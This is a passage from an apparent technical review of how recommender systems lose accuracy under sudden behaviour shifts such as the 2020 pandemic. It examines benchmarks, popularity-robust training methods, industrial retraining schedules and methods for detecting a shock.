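For REES46, the dates make such a link doubtful. *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models* (2025), which uses the same log for a different purpose, states that the log runs from October 2019 to April 2020. SASRec therefore trained on all of March. Neither paper names the countries the store served. If restrictions began there in April, the model was fully stale when the test started, but if they began in mid-March, it was not, because the training data includes about two weeks of the shock. If the store's customers faced few restrictions, the test may contain no great shock.

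The H&M model's training data covers even more of the pandemic, running to the end of June 2020 and including the whole first spring. Its 41% loss is the drop in accuracy from the period up to June to the following summer. Some of that loss would probably occur in any year, because clothing changes with the season and a model trained up to June has to predict purchases in September, when shops are selling coats.

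A placebo split, with training and testing both before the shock, would help here, but INTENT has none. The REES46 log is long enough for a modest one, with training from October to January and a test in February. Kvist and colleagues apply the same date rule again within the training data to create a validation set for choosing model settings. If the REES46 store was about equally busy each month, this second cutoff would fall at the start of March 2020. Training from October to February and testing in March would come much closer to measuring the damage from the shock, but the paper reports scores only for the later test.

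The five logs provide no evidence that models lost unusually large amounts of accuracy on the two from 2020. Kvist and colleagues claim that changed behaviour explains most of the loss on Amazon, H&M and REES46. The control lost 21% on REES46, so the claim can be true there only if SASRec lost less than 42%. If they are right, the largest loss in the benchmark, 68%, must have occurred on MicroLens or KuaiRand, in a test that lasted at most eleven days in 2022.

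### Trained before 2020, tested after it

Almost nobody seems to have tested a recommender trained before the pandemic on what people chose during it. The newspaper study, *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, trained a separate model for each period, and the supply-chain models that Lee trained before February 2020 were classifiers rather than recommenders. The one exception appears to be *HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that merges all 33 categories of Amazon's product reviews into one history per customer and splits the histories at 2020. It reports an average of 4.99 interactions per user before 2020 and 4.09 after it. These add up to the average history, so the cutoff is apparently the start of the year.

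In HORIZON, Goel and colleagues use "OOD" for users who were absent from training and "temporal extrapolation" for tests on later events. A result for "OOD users" may therefore involve no change of period. The hardest of their four tests combines unseen users with later events.

They trained four sequence models on 100,000 customers. The best two were BERT4Rec, the model from the newspaper study, and SASRec. The scores in this table are multiplied by 100, and the percentages are the changes from before the cutoff to after it.

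| Model and users | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after | Recall@100 before | Recall@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, users in training | 25.2 | 2.9 (−88%) | 46.6 | 11.0 (−76%) |
| SASRec, unseen users | 17.8 | 3.1 (−83%) | 34.6 | 11.6 (−66%) |
| BERT4Rec, users in training | 26.4 | 1.1 (−96%) | 42.9 | 17.8 (−59%) |
| BERT4Rec, unseen users | 11.8 | 1.1 (−91%) | 34.7 | 18.9 (−46%) |

Testing on a later period reduced accuracy far more than testing on unseen users, which agrees with INTENT. After the cutoff, both models did at least as well on unseen users as on those they had trained on. SASRec kept more of its accuracy at the top of the list, but BERT4Rec more often had the right item in the first hundred.

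Goel and colleagues report losses of 83% to 96% in NDCG@10, but these figures do not isolate the pandemic's effect. Each score covers the whole period after the cutoff, almost four years of Amazon reviews ending in September 2023, and the first three months of lockdowns are a small part of that. The study does not test a placebo cutoff in an earlier year, include a control such as repeat-last, or retrain any model during the period. It also does not link the losses to the pandemic.

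Several features of the test would have produced a large drop in any year. The "before" score comes from a leave-one-out split of the events before 2020, so it is inflated by the usual leak of later behaviour into training, while the "after" score is not. Many of the later items are also new: for unseen users, only 60% of the candidate items appear in the training catalogue. Goel and colleagues attribute the losses to models that represent items only by an identifier and so cannot relate a new brand to an old one. Unlike INTENT, HORIZON does not score seen and new items separately, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from new items.

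The training sample was also small. A sample of 100,000 customers with about five interactions each before 2020 would provide about 500,000 events, which could cover at most 1.5% of the dataset's 34.5 million products. One of the four models, GRU4Rec, had a recall@100 of only 0.43% before the cutoff, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

That figure also doesn't fit the scoring method Goel and colleagues describe. They state that they ranked each right item against 100 randomly drawn wrong ones. The right item would then be in the top 100 unless it came last of the 101, so even guessing would give a recall@100 of 99%. The models must have ranked far more candidates than that. Until this is cleared up, the drops within HORIZON are more informative than the scores themselves, and neither can be compared with INTENT's. SASRec kept 73% of its accuracy on Amazon in one benchmark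 and 12% to 17% in the other, but the 73% figure covers one year, one category and only seen items.

Goel and colleagues also asked language models to read a customer's history and write ten search queries for what she might want next, which avoids the problem of missing vectors. The best of three small models from 2024 and 2025 found the right product in its top ten only 2.1% of the time. Its training text may well come from after 2020, so this poor result suggests that up-to-date general knowledge is not enough to predict what a particular customer will buy.

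### Losses without a shock

Older studies show how much accuracy recommenders can lose when nothing unusual has happened. *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (2019) trained models on two months of data and then tested them for ten days without daily retraining. On DIGI, a shopping log, no algorithm lost more than 10% on any metric. On NOWP, a log of music listening, the algorithms lost about 15% to 50% of their hit rate and up to 85% of their MRR, because the right songs often stayed on the list but ranked lower.

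A single figure for "normal ageing" is therefore of little use. A 30% fall in hit rate within ten days would clearly signal a problem for the shop but would be ordinary for the music service. The algorithms also differed greatly on the same log, and neither neural networks nor simpler methods had a consistent advantage. To recognise a shock, a company needs a record of how its own model normally loses accuracy over time.

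Retraining does not guarantee steady accuracy. In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Scheidt and Beel followed six older algorithms over ten sets of film, shop and business ratings, all of which end by 2014. At each step, usually a year, they retrained every algorithm from scratch on all the data so far and tested it on the last 20% of each user's ratings. The study therefore does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it isn't retrained. Accuracy still changed over time on nine of the ten datasets, and in most cases the accuracy of all six algorithms rose and fell together.

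The algorithms' NDCG on Amazon's toy reviews fell by around 90%, from between 0.02 and 0.09 in the first year to between 0.001 and 0.01 in 2014, even with regular retraining and no pandemic. Scheidt and Beel do not determine the cause, but a likely one is that the catalogue grew, which gave the algorithms more candidates to choose from. HORIZON also compares two periods on an Amazon catalogue, and catalogue growth may have caused some of the drop it reports.

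## Training methods meant to withstand popularity shifts

Retraining a stale model requires purchases made after the shock, and there are few of these in the first days. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to train models that lose less accuracy while stale. Most try to keep an item's popularity from affecting its score.

In the invented shop, every customer likes phone cases and masks equally, so a model unaffected by popularity gives both products the same score and has to choose between them at random.

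| Share of purchases matching the top suggestion | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Model with old popularity | 99% | 9% |
| Model without popularity | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained model with popularity | 99% | 91% |

Removing popularity from the model lowers the shop's accuracy by 49 points in every ordinary week and raises it by 41 points after the shock, until the shop can retrain. Real customers differ in taste, so a real model without popularity would do better than chance and lose less accuracy in ordinary weeks. Most of the papers, however, report no such loss.

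An older remedy, reweighting, divides the training loss for each purchase by the item's popularity. In the shop, each of the 900 case purchases would count 1/900 and each of the ten mask purchases 1/10, so both products would have the same total weight. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues object that this assumes every item will be equally popular in the future.

### Separating preference from popularity

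Their own method, InvCF, gives every user and item two vectors. One encoder, which can be matrix factorisation or LightGCN, learns a preference vector from the identity of the user or item. A second encoder of the same design learns a popularity vector from the number of past interactions alone. Training minimises

L = L_rep + λ₁ L_aug + λ₂ L_dis.

L_rep is the softmax loss, computed once with the preference vectors and once with the popularity vectors. L_aug joins the two vectors end to end but replaces the popularity part with that of another user or item chosen at random, and penalises the model if it no longer predicts the purchase. For example, a customer who bought a phone case should still get a high score for it when the case is given the popularity vector of a slow seller. L_dis is the distance correlation between the two kinds of vector, which is zero only when they are statistically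 independent. After training, the system drops the popularity vectors and ranks items using only the preference vectors.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested InvCF on a log of Tencent short videos, using test sets with progressively flatter popularity. They compared it with IPS-CN, a reweighting method, and S-DRO, which trains for the worst case. They also tried two other penalties for keeping the vectors apart, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and L2 distance. The scores below are NDCG@20 with matrix factorisation, and the last column is the score under the strongest shift divided by the ordinary score.

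| Training method | Ordinary data | Mildest shift | Strongest shift | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.0542 | 0.0167 | 0.0081 | 15% |
| IPS-CN | 0.0329 | 0.0273 | 0.0147 | 45% |
| S-DRO | 0.0810 | 0.0311 | 0.0144 | 18% |
| InvCF, distance correlation | 0.0748 | 0.0342 | 0.0165 | 22% |
| InvCF, MMD | 0.0475 | 0.0355 | 0.0182 | 38% |
| InvCF, L2 | 0.0863 | 0.0279 | 0.0135 | 16% |

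Under the strongest shift, standard InvCF beats IPS-CN by 12% and scores twice as high as the plain model. It also beats the plain model by 38% on ordinary data. However, protection against shift does reduce accuracy on ordinary data. The three versions of InvCF differ only in their penalty, and the better a version does on ordinary data, the worse it does under shift. The MMD version, which does best under shift, falls below even the plain model on ordinary data. In standard InvCF, something else in the method more than makes up for the lost accuracy.

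The training loss probably explains most of InvCF's improvement over the plain model. On Yahoo!R3, a music dataset whose test set consists of ratings for randomly chosen songs, the plain model scored 0.0476, a model with only the softmax loss scored 0.0688, and InvCF scored 0.0732. Switching to the softmax loss therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement, and a shop could make that switch without separating preference from popularity. On Meituan, a food-ordering log split into weekdays and weekends, InvCF beat the plain model even though the tuned value of λ₂, the weight on the penalty for mixing preference and popularity, was zero.

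### Learning the shortcut first

PopGo, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, works in two stages. The first trains a "shortcut model", which has the same design as the recommender but receives only the counts of past interactions, so items with equal counts share one vector. Its output β, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely user u is to choose item i based on popularity alone. After five passes through the data, the shortcut model stays fixed.

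The second stage trains the recommender itself. It multiplies the recommender's score α by β inside the softmax loss:

loss = −ln [ exp(α_ui β_ui / τ) / Σ_j exp(α_uj β_uj / τ) ]

The sum runs over the chosen item and a sample of items the user did not choose, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. Suppose a customer bought a phone case with β = 0.9 and a mask with β = 0.3. For α × β to reach 0.27 for both items, the recommender has to give the case a score of α = 0.3 and the mask a score of α = 0.9. The mask purchase therefore has more influence on what the recommender learns about her taste. When the recommender goes live, it drops β and ranks items by α.

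Zhang, Ma and colleagues justify the design with information theory, arguing that the recommender learns only the information about a purchase that a user and an item provide beyond their popularity. Their derivation requires adding the two scores inside the exponential, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. PopGo's training loss multiplies the scores instead, so the argument better supports a variant that adds them than PopGo itself.

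The experiments are more persuasive, though not entirely. With matrix factorisation on the Tencent log, PopGo raised NDCG@20 from 0.0871 to 0.1286 on ordinary data and from 0.0069 to 0.0103 on a popularity-balanced test set. SAM-REG, a method that penalises any correlation between scores and popularity, reached a similar 0.0101 on the balanced set but only 0.0419 on ordinary data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that PopGo generalises better, whereas its rivals gain accuracy on one kind of data but lose it on the other.

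PopGo is more accurate than plain matrix factorisation on both the ordinary and balanced tests, but it is hardly more robust. Plain matrix factorisation kept 7.9% of its ordinary score on the balanced set, and PopGo kept 8.0%. On the other three logs with this comparison, the share PopGo kept was at most 2.4 points higher, and on one it was slightly lower. With LightGCN, PopGo raised the share more, from 5% to 9% on Tencent and from 12% to 16% on Yelp. The choice of loss may again explain part of the gain, since plain matrix factorisation used BPR, but removing PopGo's shortcut model did lower accuracy on both tests.

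### A setting that nobody can tune in advance

Both teams also sorted film ratings from the Chinese site Douban by date, then trained their methods on the first 70% and tested them on the last 20%. PopGo improved NDCG@20 by 30% with matrix factorisation and by 10% with LightGCN. InvCF improved it by 9% and 14% respectively.

The PopGo and InvCF papers report conflicting results for the rival methods, although they share four authors and use the same log. One of these methods, MACR, estimates how much of each predicted score comes from popularity and subtracts it. With matrix factorisation, MACR scored 0.0163 in the PopGo paper, about a third of the plain model's score, but 0.0584 in the InvCF paper, slightly above the plain model.

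The gap probably comes from c, the constant that controls how much popularity MACR subtracts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues set c to 40 by hand, noting that tuning it on ordinary validation data would have picked a value so small that MACR turned back into the plain model. In the InvCF experiments, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues searched only values of c well below 1.

A company would face the same problem before a shock. It can tune its recommender only on ordinary data, where the best amount of protection against popularity shifts is often close to none. To keep the protection, its engineers would have to accept a lower score in every test they ran, based on a guess about future conditions they cannot test.

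### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training makes that guess explicit. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the log, while robust training minimises the largest average loss over a whole set 𝒬 of possible distributions:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. In the simplest version, each distribution in the set is one group of customers. Suppose 900 customers have a loss of 0.2 each and 100 have a loss of 2.0. A change to the model lowers the first figure to 0.1 and raises the second to 2.5. The average falls from 0.38 to 0.34, so ordinary training accepts the change. Robust training rejects it because the worst group is now worse off.

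S-DRO, a 2022 method of this kind, had one of the best scores on ordinary Tencent data with matrix factorisation. It was less reliable with LightGCN. Under the strongest shift it scored 0.0110, slightly below the plain model's 0.0114, and on Meituan's weekend data it scored 0.229 to the plain model's 0.257. On the later Douban ratings it made no difference to matrix factorisation but improved LightGCN by 11%.

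DR-GNN (2024) applies the same principle to graph-based recommenders. *Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Lan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with LightGCN under several kinds of shift. DR-GNN's NDCG@20 was 15% higher than LightGCN's under a temporal shift on the Food dataset, but lower under a popularity shift on Douban (0.0015 versus 0.0019).

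This training protects only against the distributions in 𝒬, which are usually reweighted versions of the old log. Masks made up 1.1% of the invented shop's sales before the shock and 91% after it. If 𝒬 allows each purchase to count up to ten times as much as before, training covers a mask share of only up to 11%. Covering 91% would require weights more than 80 times the original, and training would then also have to account for every other slow seller becoming a bestseller. Reweighting also cannot add a product that nobody had bought.

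### Adapting to the new period without new purchases

DT3OR, by Yang and colleagues, leaves the original training alone and updates the model once the shift has happened. It needs the new characteristics of users and items, such as a customer's current spending level, but no purchases from the new period. The updates work as follows:

1. The trained recommender computes vectors from the new characteristics and the old interactions, and a small network fuses the user and item vectors.
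2. A clustering algorithm gives each fused vector a probability of belonging to each of a few interest groups. Four or five groups worked best.
3. A sharpening formula, p_i = q_i^(1/T) / Σ_j q_j^(1/T), exaggerates these probabilities, and training pulls the original probabilities towards the sharpened ones.
4. A second loss draws confident members of the same group together and pushes the centres of different groups apart.

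After ten rounds of this, the model makes its recommendations. With T = 0.1, a value Yang and colleagues used on three of their five datasets, a customer's probabilities of belonging to two groups move from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.98 and 0.02. The procedure raises the probability of the groups that the model already rated most likely. This should help if the old interest groups still exist and people have only moved between them. If a lockdown has created a new group, such as parents suddenly teaching at home, the model may give those parents a high probability of belonging to the wrong group.

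Yang and colleagues offer a proof that such updates reduce the recommendation error, but it assumes that the gradients of the clustering loss and the recommendation loss point in similar directions. A company cannot check this assumption without purchases from the new period. The proof also requires the recommendation loss to be convex in the model's parameters, but the supporting calculation shows only that it is convex in the model's output scores, which does not imply convexity in the parameters of a neural network.

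After training on weekday orders at Meituan, DT3OR reached a recall@50 of 4.15% on weekend orders, compared with 3.72% for DR-GNN and 3.68% for COR, the model it started from. Its recall@100 was barely higher than COR's (5.83% against 5.78%), so the updates mostly moved correct items higher up the list. The gain in recall@50 over COR was larger in weekday/weekend tests on Amazon books (4.12% to 5.07%) and Steam games (13.44% to 15.72%), but small for Yelp users who had changed location (14.16% to 14.41%).

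None of these tests measures how the updates affect accuracy in normal times. Yang and colleagues warn that too many update rounds may erase what the model learned in its original training, and they leave the right number of rounds as an open problem. That number would be easiest to misjudge in a false alarm, when nothing has changed and every round can only do harm.

### The pandemic as a hidden common cause

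Zhao and colleagues start with an example in which a model trained on pandemic data can learn a false link between masks and fitness equipment. After the pandemic ends, the model keeps recommending dumbbells to anyone who buys a mask. Their remedy, CausalDiffRec, uses backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference. An invented log of 2,000 customers, half from lockdown weeks and half from normal weeks, illustrates the formula.

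| | Bought masks | Of these, bought dumbbells | Bought no masks | Of these, bought dumbbells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown weeks | 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Normal weeks | 20 | 1 (5%) | 980 | 49 (5%) |
| Whole log | 620 | 301 (49%) | 1,380 | 249 (18%) |

Within either period, a mask purchase is no guide to whether someone wants dumbbells. Over the whole log, mask buyers seem almost three times as likely to buy them. Backdoor adjustment estimates the probability in each environment e separately and then averages:

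P(Y | do(G)) = Σ_e P(e) · P(Y | G, e),

where G stands for past interactions and Y for the next purchase. This gives ½ × 50% + ½ × 5% = 27.5% for mask buyers and everyone else alike, and the false link disappears.

Real logs have no environment labels, so CausalDiffRec simulates environments by adding and removing links in the network of users and items to create several altered copies. A second component estimates which environment each copy represents. A diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise in small steps, then builds vectors meant to work in every environment. On Yelp data with a popularity shift, CausalDiffRec scored an NDCG@20 of 0.0055, compared with 0.0049 for the best competing method, InvPref, and 0.0016 for LightGCN. Zhao and colleagues report that it also beat LightGCN on ordinary data, which they attribute partly to the extra information it uses about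 users and items.

The approach works better at the end of a pandemic than at the beginning. A log that ends in February 2020 contains no lockdown weeks to average over, and randomly edited copies of it are unlikely to resemble lockdown data. Even when the log includes both lockdown and normal weeks, the adjusted prediction of 27.5% is too low for a lockdown week and too high for a normal one. A model that could distinguish the two would correctly predict 50% for lockdown weeks and 5% for normal ones.

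*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to generative recommenders. Its error bound suggests that training can limit the damage from an unpredictable shift by making the model rely less on whatever shifted.

Sales promotions are easier to handle because the shop plans them. It knows the dates and discounts in advance, and its log usually contains earlier promotions. The model can therefore take the promotion as an input and predict user behavior with or without it, so there is no need to infer a hidden environment. Success on promotions would be weak evidence that a method can handle pandemics, because shops don't know when one will start and most logs don't contain an earlier one.

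### Would the gains carry over?

None of these experiments tests on a real abrupt event. The percentages below are changes in NDCG@20 from the plain model. Where there are two, the first is for matrix factorisation and the second for LightGCN.

| Method | Constructed or recurring shift | Later period | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvCF | Flattened popularity, random ratings, weekends | Douban: +9%, +14% | Better than plain |
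| PopGo | Balanced popularity, random ratings | Douban: +30%, +10% | Better than plain |
| S-DRO | Same tests as InvCF | Douban: 0%, +11% | Better than plain |
| DT3OR | Weekends, new locations, synthetic data | None | No result |
| CausalDiffRec | Popularity and exposure shifts | Food, "temporal shift": +26% (LightGCN only) | Better than plain |

Most of these methods assume that users' preferences stay fixed, but a pandemic changes them. InvCF states the assumption formally, as the condition that popularity adds nothing to the prediction once a user's preference is known. In spring 2020 this would have failed in two ways. Preferences changed, so the part of the model meant to be stable also became outdated. Items' new popularity also became one of the best clues to what a given person would choose next, as it probably was for readers of DER STANDARD.

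The second failure continues after retraining. In the invented shop, a popularity-free model retrained on fresh data still matches only 50% of purchases, because it doesn't use current popularity, the one fact that would help. An ordinary retrained model matches 91%. A company that adopted a popularity-free method to protect against shocks could therefore recover more slowly from one, unless it added current popularity back into the ranking as a separate, frequently updated term.

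The papers only partly answer the objection. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues leave more general shifts to future work. Zhang, Ma and colleagues say PopGo mainly targets popularity bias, but argue that it keeps the useful part of popularity's influence and discards only the misleading part. But that distinction comes from the old data, and a shock can change which part is useful.

Yang and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem directly, because they designed DT3OR for changing preferences. One of their examples is a man whose income rises until buying a house becomes a priority. But the change has to appear in the characteristics the system records, and a customer who starts buying masks in March may have the same age, address and spending level as in February. Zhao and colleagues include in their causal diagram events that change purchases directly, such as holidays, when people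 buy holiday goods regardless of what they bought before. But they also assume that whatever the stable part of the model fails to explain is independent of the environment, which rules out most of these events' direct effect.

The reported gains may also not hold outside the original experiments. When Zhao and colleagues ran InvCF on KuaiRec, a short-video dataset, its NDCG@20 was 0.219, about half of LightGCN's 0.427. On Yelp, its recall@20 was 0.0013, compared with 0.0035 for LightGCN. On Food, however, InvCF had the highest recall@10 of any method, 0.0382, although the paper presents CausalDiffRec's 0.0281 as the best result. Because InvCF doubled the plain model's score in one group's experiments and roughly halved it in another's, it is a poor basis for planning.

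Both Zhang teams also removed some of the hardest cases from their data by dropping every user and item with fewer than ten interactions. Their methods, like other pure collaborative filters, have no useful vector for a product that first went on sale after training.

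## Detecting a shock and retraining in live systems

Whatever training method a company uses, it eventually has to retrain its recommender on data from after the shock. Grubhub, an American restaurant delivery service, tested regular retraining on its customers. *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) reports that, compared with a model that was never retrained, weekly retraining raised the purchase-through rate by 2.5% and daily retraining raised it by 20.3%. Egg does not define the rate, but it is presumably the share of recommendations that lead to an order.

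The paper gives no dates, duration, number of users or confidence intervals for the test. It mentions the pandemic once, as an example of drift, along with regional holidays such as Cinco de Mayo. Egg quotes cloud prices from early 2021, so the test may well have run during the pandemic, but the paper does not separate the value of retraining during a shock from its value in an ordinary month.

The gap between the weekly and daily figures is also odd. A model that Grubhub retrains every Monday is as fresh on Mondays as one that it retrains daily. If orders are spread evenly over the week, Mondays alone should give the weekly model a seventh of the daily model's gain, or 2.9%, even if it brings no gain on the other six days. The weekly model's reported gain was only 2.5%. Either new data loses nearly all its value within a day, or the test was too short or too noisy to compare the two schedules.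 If the test lasted only a week or so, the weekly retraining may have happened just once, near the end.

Comparing two groups that received the same model would have shown how much the rate varies by chance. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) describes a two-week test of a new search-ranking model at the online marketplace Shopee that included such a comparison. The two groups with the same model did not differ significantly, while the new model raised sales per user by 1.75%. Shopee then withdrew the new model for a week, and sales fell by 1.21%. Grubhub's paper does not report comparing identical groups or withdrawing the model.

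### Starting again or carrying on

The simplest way to retrain is to build a new model each day from a sliding window, such as the latest four days of data. Each day the window drops the oldest day and adds the newest, so a four-day window reprocesses three-quarters of the previous day's data. Incremental updating avoids this by training the existing model only on the new day's data.

Egg reasons that incremental updating can divide the cost by as much as the number of days in the window. A typical job at Grubhub took three hours on 30 days of data and cost about $1,080 a month, so it could become at most 30 times cheaper. Egg reports a 45-fold saving without deriving it, though a saving that large is possible because some of the models in the paper trained on 80 days of data. The introduction attributes the 20.3% gain to daily retraining, but the results section attributes a gain of "+20%"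 to incremental updates. If both describe the same test, that test cannot show which change helped.

Incremental updating can make a model lose what it learned from older data. Katsileros, Mandilaras and colleagues (2022), in *An Incremental Learning framework for Large-scale CTR Prediction*, found this in live tests at Taboola, which places ads and recommended articles on other websites. A model trained only on new clicks earned less revenue than the company's standard model.

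Their solution uses two models of equal size. Each day, Taboola trains a "teacher" from scratch on 14 days of data, which takes about two and a half hours. Every four hours, it copies the teacher's weights into a "student" and trains the student for about 12 minutes on the latest few hours of data, with the loss

L = CE(clicks, student) + α · CE(teacher, student).

CE is cross-entropy. It measures how far the student's predictions are from the recorded clicks in the first term and from the teacher's predictions in the second. The second term helps the student retain what the teacher has learned. In a test of about two months, training with this loss raised revenue per thousand impressions by 0.61%, and both clicks and revenue rose on newly introduced items.

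In a shock, the same term would slow the student's adaptation, because the teacher's data would be mostly out of date. Three days after a lockdown, 11 of its 14 days of data would still come from before the lockdown. Taboola could temporarily lower α, but Katsileros and colleagues do not report a test during a shock.

LinkedIn compared incremental updates with full retraining for the model that predicts clicks on promoted jobs. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that incremental updates cut training time by 71%, with no significant difference in revenue. LinkedIn trains a new model from scratch after every 15 updates, because offline tests suggested that the updates should not run longer than that.

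### Other live tests of freshness

Pinterest's test separates the effect of model ageing from other influences better than Grubhub's. *TransAct* (2023) describes a component that feeds a user's latest 100 actions into the model ranking the home feed. Pinterest compared models with and without this component, first leaving both unchanged and then retraining both. The component's advantage in saved posts shrank over two weeks when neither model was retrained, and was larger when both were. The paper shows this only in a graph, without giving the size of the difference.

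The comparison model was not retrained either, so the shrinking advantage suggests that the model with real-time inputs became outdated faster than the one without them. A model with real-time inputs therefore still needs retraining, and may need it sooner if the meaning of recent actions changes quickly. Pinterest retrains the model from scratch twice a week.

Some of the early advantage may have come from novelty. *Personalized Transformer-based Ranking for e-Commerce at Yandex* (2023) reports a similar pattern, with a much larger gain in the first few days than later, even though the company recalculated its user and item vectors daily. But novelty alone would not explain why retraining helped at Pinterest.

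ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reports a far larger effect. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) compared continuous training with batch training on a live ads model for seven days. AUC was 14.0% to 18.1% higher each day with continuous training, but they do not give the AUC values or the batch model's age. They found a much smaller difference in an offline test on a public log of ad clicks, in which they simulated two days of updates at different intervals after five days of ordinary training.

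| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

The total gain from more frequent updates was less than 0.5%. Updating every five hours produced about two-thirds of it, and going from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. The effect of two days of ordinary ageing is far too small to explain the live result, so the live batch model may have been very old, or the ads may have changed unusually fast.

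In *Online Matching* (2023), Google engineers added an artificial delay before a video recommender could learn from users' reactions to new items. The system became worse at identifying poor videos, and the click rate on the items it was trying out fell. The experiment changed only the delay, while the other tests often change the training method too. However, it tested a system for exploring new items rather than a complete recommender.

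In LinkedIn's advertising system, too, fresh data seems to matter most for new items. *Lambda Learner* (2020) describes a model with a general part and a small correction for each ad, campaign and advertiser. LinkedIn began updating the corrections within minutes, where batch training had taken 8 to 24 hours. Revenue from new advertisers rose by 2.59% and engagement by 1.76%, while results for existing advertisers improved only modestly. The paper gives no dates or design for the live test, but the pattern agrees with Taboola's. In the first week of a panic, even an old product such as masks resembles a new one, because its sales history is a poor guide to current demand.

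Some models lose accuracy much more slowly. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) found that a model more than two months out of date kept most of its advantage over a basic one. For ads at Yandex, *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) found in offline tests that delays in updating users' vectors did little harm, but that computing them with a six-month-old model reduced the measured gain by 3.40 points. Neither result shows how fast a model would lose accuracy in a shock, and none of the live tests is dated to the start of one.

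### How much history to keep

Many large systems now update at least daily. LinkedIn's feed model starts with three weeks of data and receives daily incremental updates, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). During the live tests reported in *TubiFM* (2026), the video service Tubi retrained its new ranking model every day on recent viewing. Such systems start learning from new behavior within about a day of a shock, but most of their training data may predate the shock for weeks.

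Suppose the invented shop ranks products by total sales in its training window. In the panic, its weekly sales of phone cases fell from 900 to 300, and its weekly sales of masks rose from 10 to 3,000. The table assumes that sales change overnight and that each phase lasts long enough to fill the window.

| Training window | Time until masks rank first in the panic | Time until cases rank first after it |
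|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 days | 5 days |
| 4 weeks | 7 days | 21 days |
| 1 year | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |

Masks move to the top of the ranking once panic weeks make up a quarter of the training window. The return to the normal ranking takes three times as long, because panic weeks contain more sales and so carry more weight in the total. A company that has seen its model recover from the shock may therefore be surprised when the model fails for longer after life returns to normal.

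A short window shortens both delays but makes the estimates noisier. If a product sells four units in an average week, random variation alone typically moves a one-week count by two units, or 50%. Over a year, the expected count is 208 and the typical variation is about 14, or 7%. Most items in a large catalogue sell slowly, so a model trained on one week of data would rank many of them largely by chance. Instacart's cut to ten days or less suited a stock predictor, but a similar cut could do more harm to a recommender with many slow-selling items.

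The best length for the training window depends on the model. In *History-Augmented Collaborative Filtering for Financial Recommendations* (2021), one form of matrix factorisation did best with about one month of data and another with about two, and both got worse with more. The paper's own method, which also uses the recent history of users and items, kept improving as the window grew. Similarly, a year of data helped a DoorDash forecasting model that received recent demand as an input. Hidasi and Czapp warn that offline tests on short windows favour models that memorise, partly because behaviour changes less within a short window. A team that shortens its window in a crisis and then compares models on that window may therefore choose the wrong model.

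A model can gradually give old data less weight instead of dropping it at a fixed cutoff date. *Lambda Learner* multiplies the weight of all past data by a forgetting factor δ at each update. With δ = 0.95 and hourly updates, an observation's weight halves about every 13.5 hours. In the paper's experiments, small batches of new data needed a higher δ, because a lower one would make the model follow the noise in each batch. Over 72 hours, a model with hourly updates showed no significant decline, while one without updates clearly got worse.

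*LiRank* (2024) describes another option, in which LinkedIn penalises each update for moving the model's weights too far from those of the previous model and the original one. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the original counts. In offline tests, six daily updates raised the estimated rate of likes, comments and reposts by 1.02% compared with the original model, and each update took 96% less training time. At the start of a shock, a strong penalty for moving away from the original would slow the model's adaptation. At the end it could help, because the original still reflects users' old habits, but LinkedIn does not report testing this.

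### Finding out that behaviour has changed

The airline whose purchase classifier fell to chance illustrates two ways of detecting a shock. The first, fast generalised subset scanning, looks only at inputs, so it can work before anyone knows whether customers bought anything. It gives each value in the new data a p-value for how unusual it would have been in the training data. If nothing has changed, about 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05. The scan searches for a group of bookings and characteristics with far more low p-values than that, and Garg and colleagues score each group with the Berk–Jones statistic:

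score = N × [q ln(q/α) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))].

Here N is the number of p-values in the group and q is the share below α. With 1,000 p-values and α = 0.05, the score is 140 if 200 are below α and zero if only the expected 50 are. The scan tries several values of α and keeps the highest score.

The second method, a causal forest, looks for changes in purchase behaviour. It treats the pandemic like a medical treatment and estimates its effect on customers with characteristics x:

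τ(x) = E[Y | x, after the shock] − E[Y | x, before the shock],

where Y is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The forest consists of many decision trees that sort customers into similar groups and compare purchase rates within them. A positive τ means that such customers have become more likely to buy. To estimate it, the forest needs purchases from after the shock. It also cannot separate the pandemic from anything else that changed at the same time, such as the season.

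In a simulation of airline seat sales with an artificial change in customer arrivals, the scan flagged 26.0% of test points. The causal forest flagged 23.3% as more likely to buy and 0.6% as less likely. Garg and colleagues consider the forest's result superior, but they do not report what share of the points had changed, so the rates of missed changes and false alarms are unknown. The scan missed the largest cluster of new customers and flagged only those beyond it. Some of the forest's 23.3% may be false alarms, because they mention a change in how customers arrived but not in how customers chose.

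The forest also had a large advantage because Garg and colleagues put 40% of the simulated test points into its training data. On the airline's real bookings, they trained it on records up to August 2020 and tested it on September, six months into the pandemic. A test that late is useful for understanding what changed, but it comes much too late to show whether the forest could have warned the airline of the shock.

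To get an earlier one, they propose a two-stage alarm:

1. The scan checks batches of new bookings against normal behaviour.
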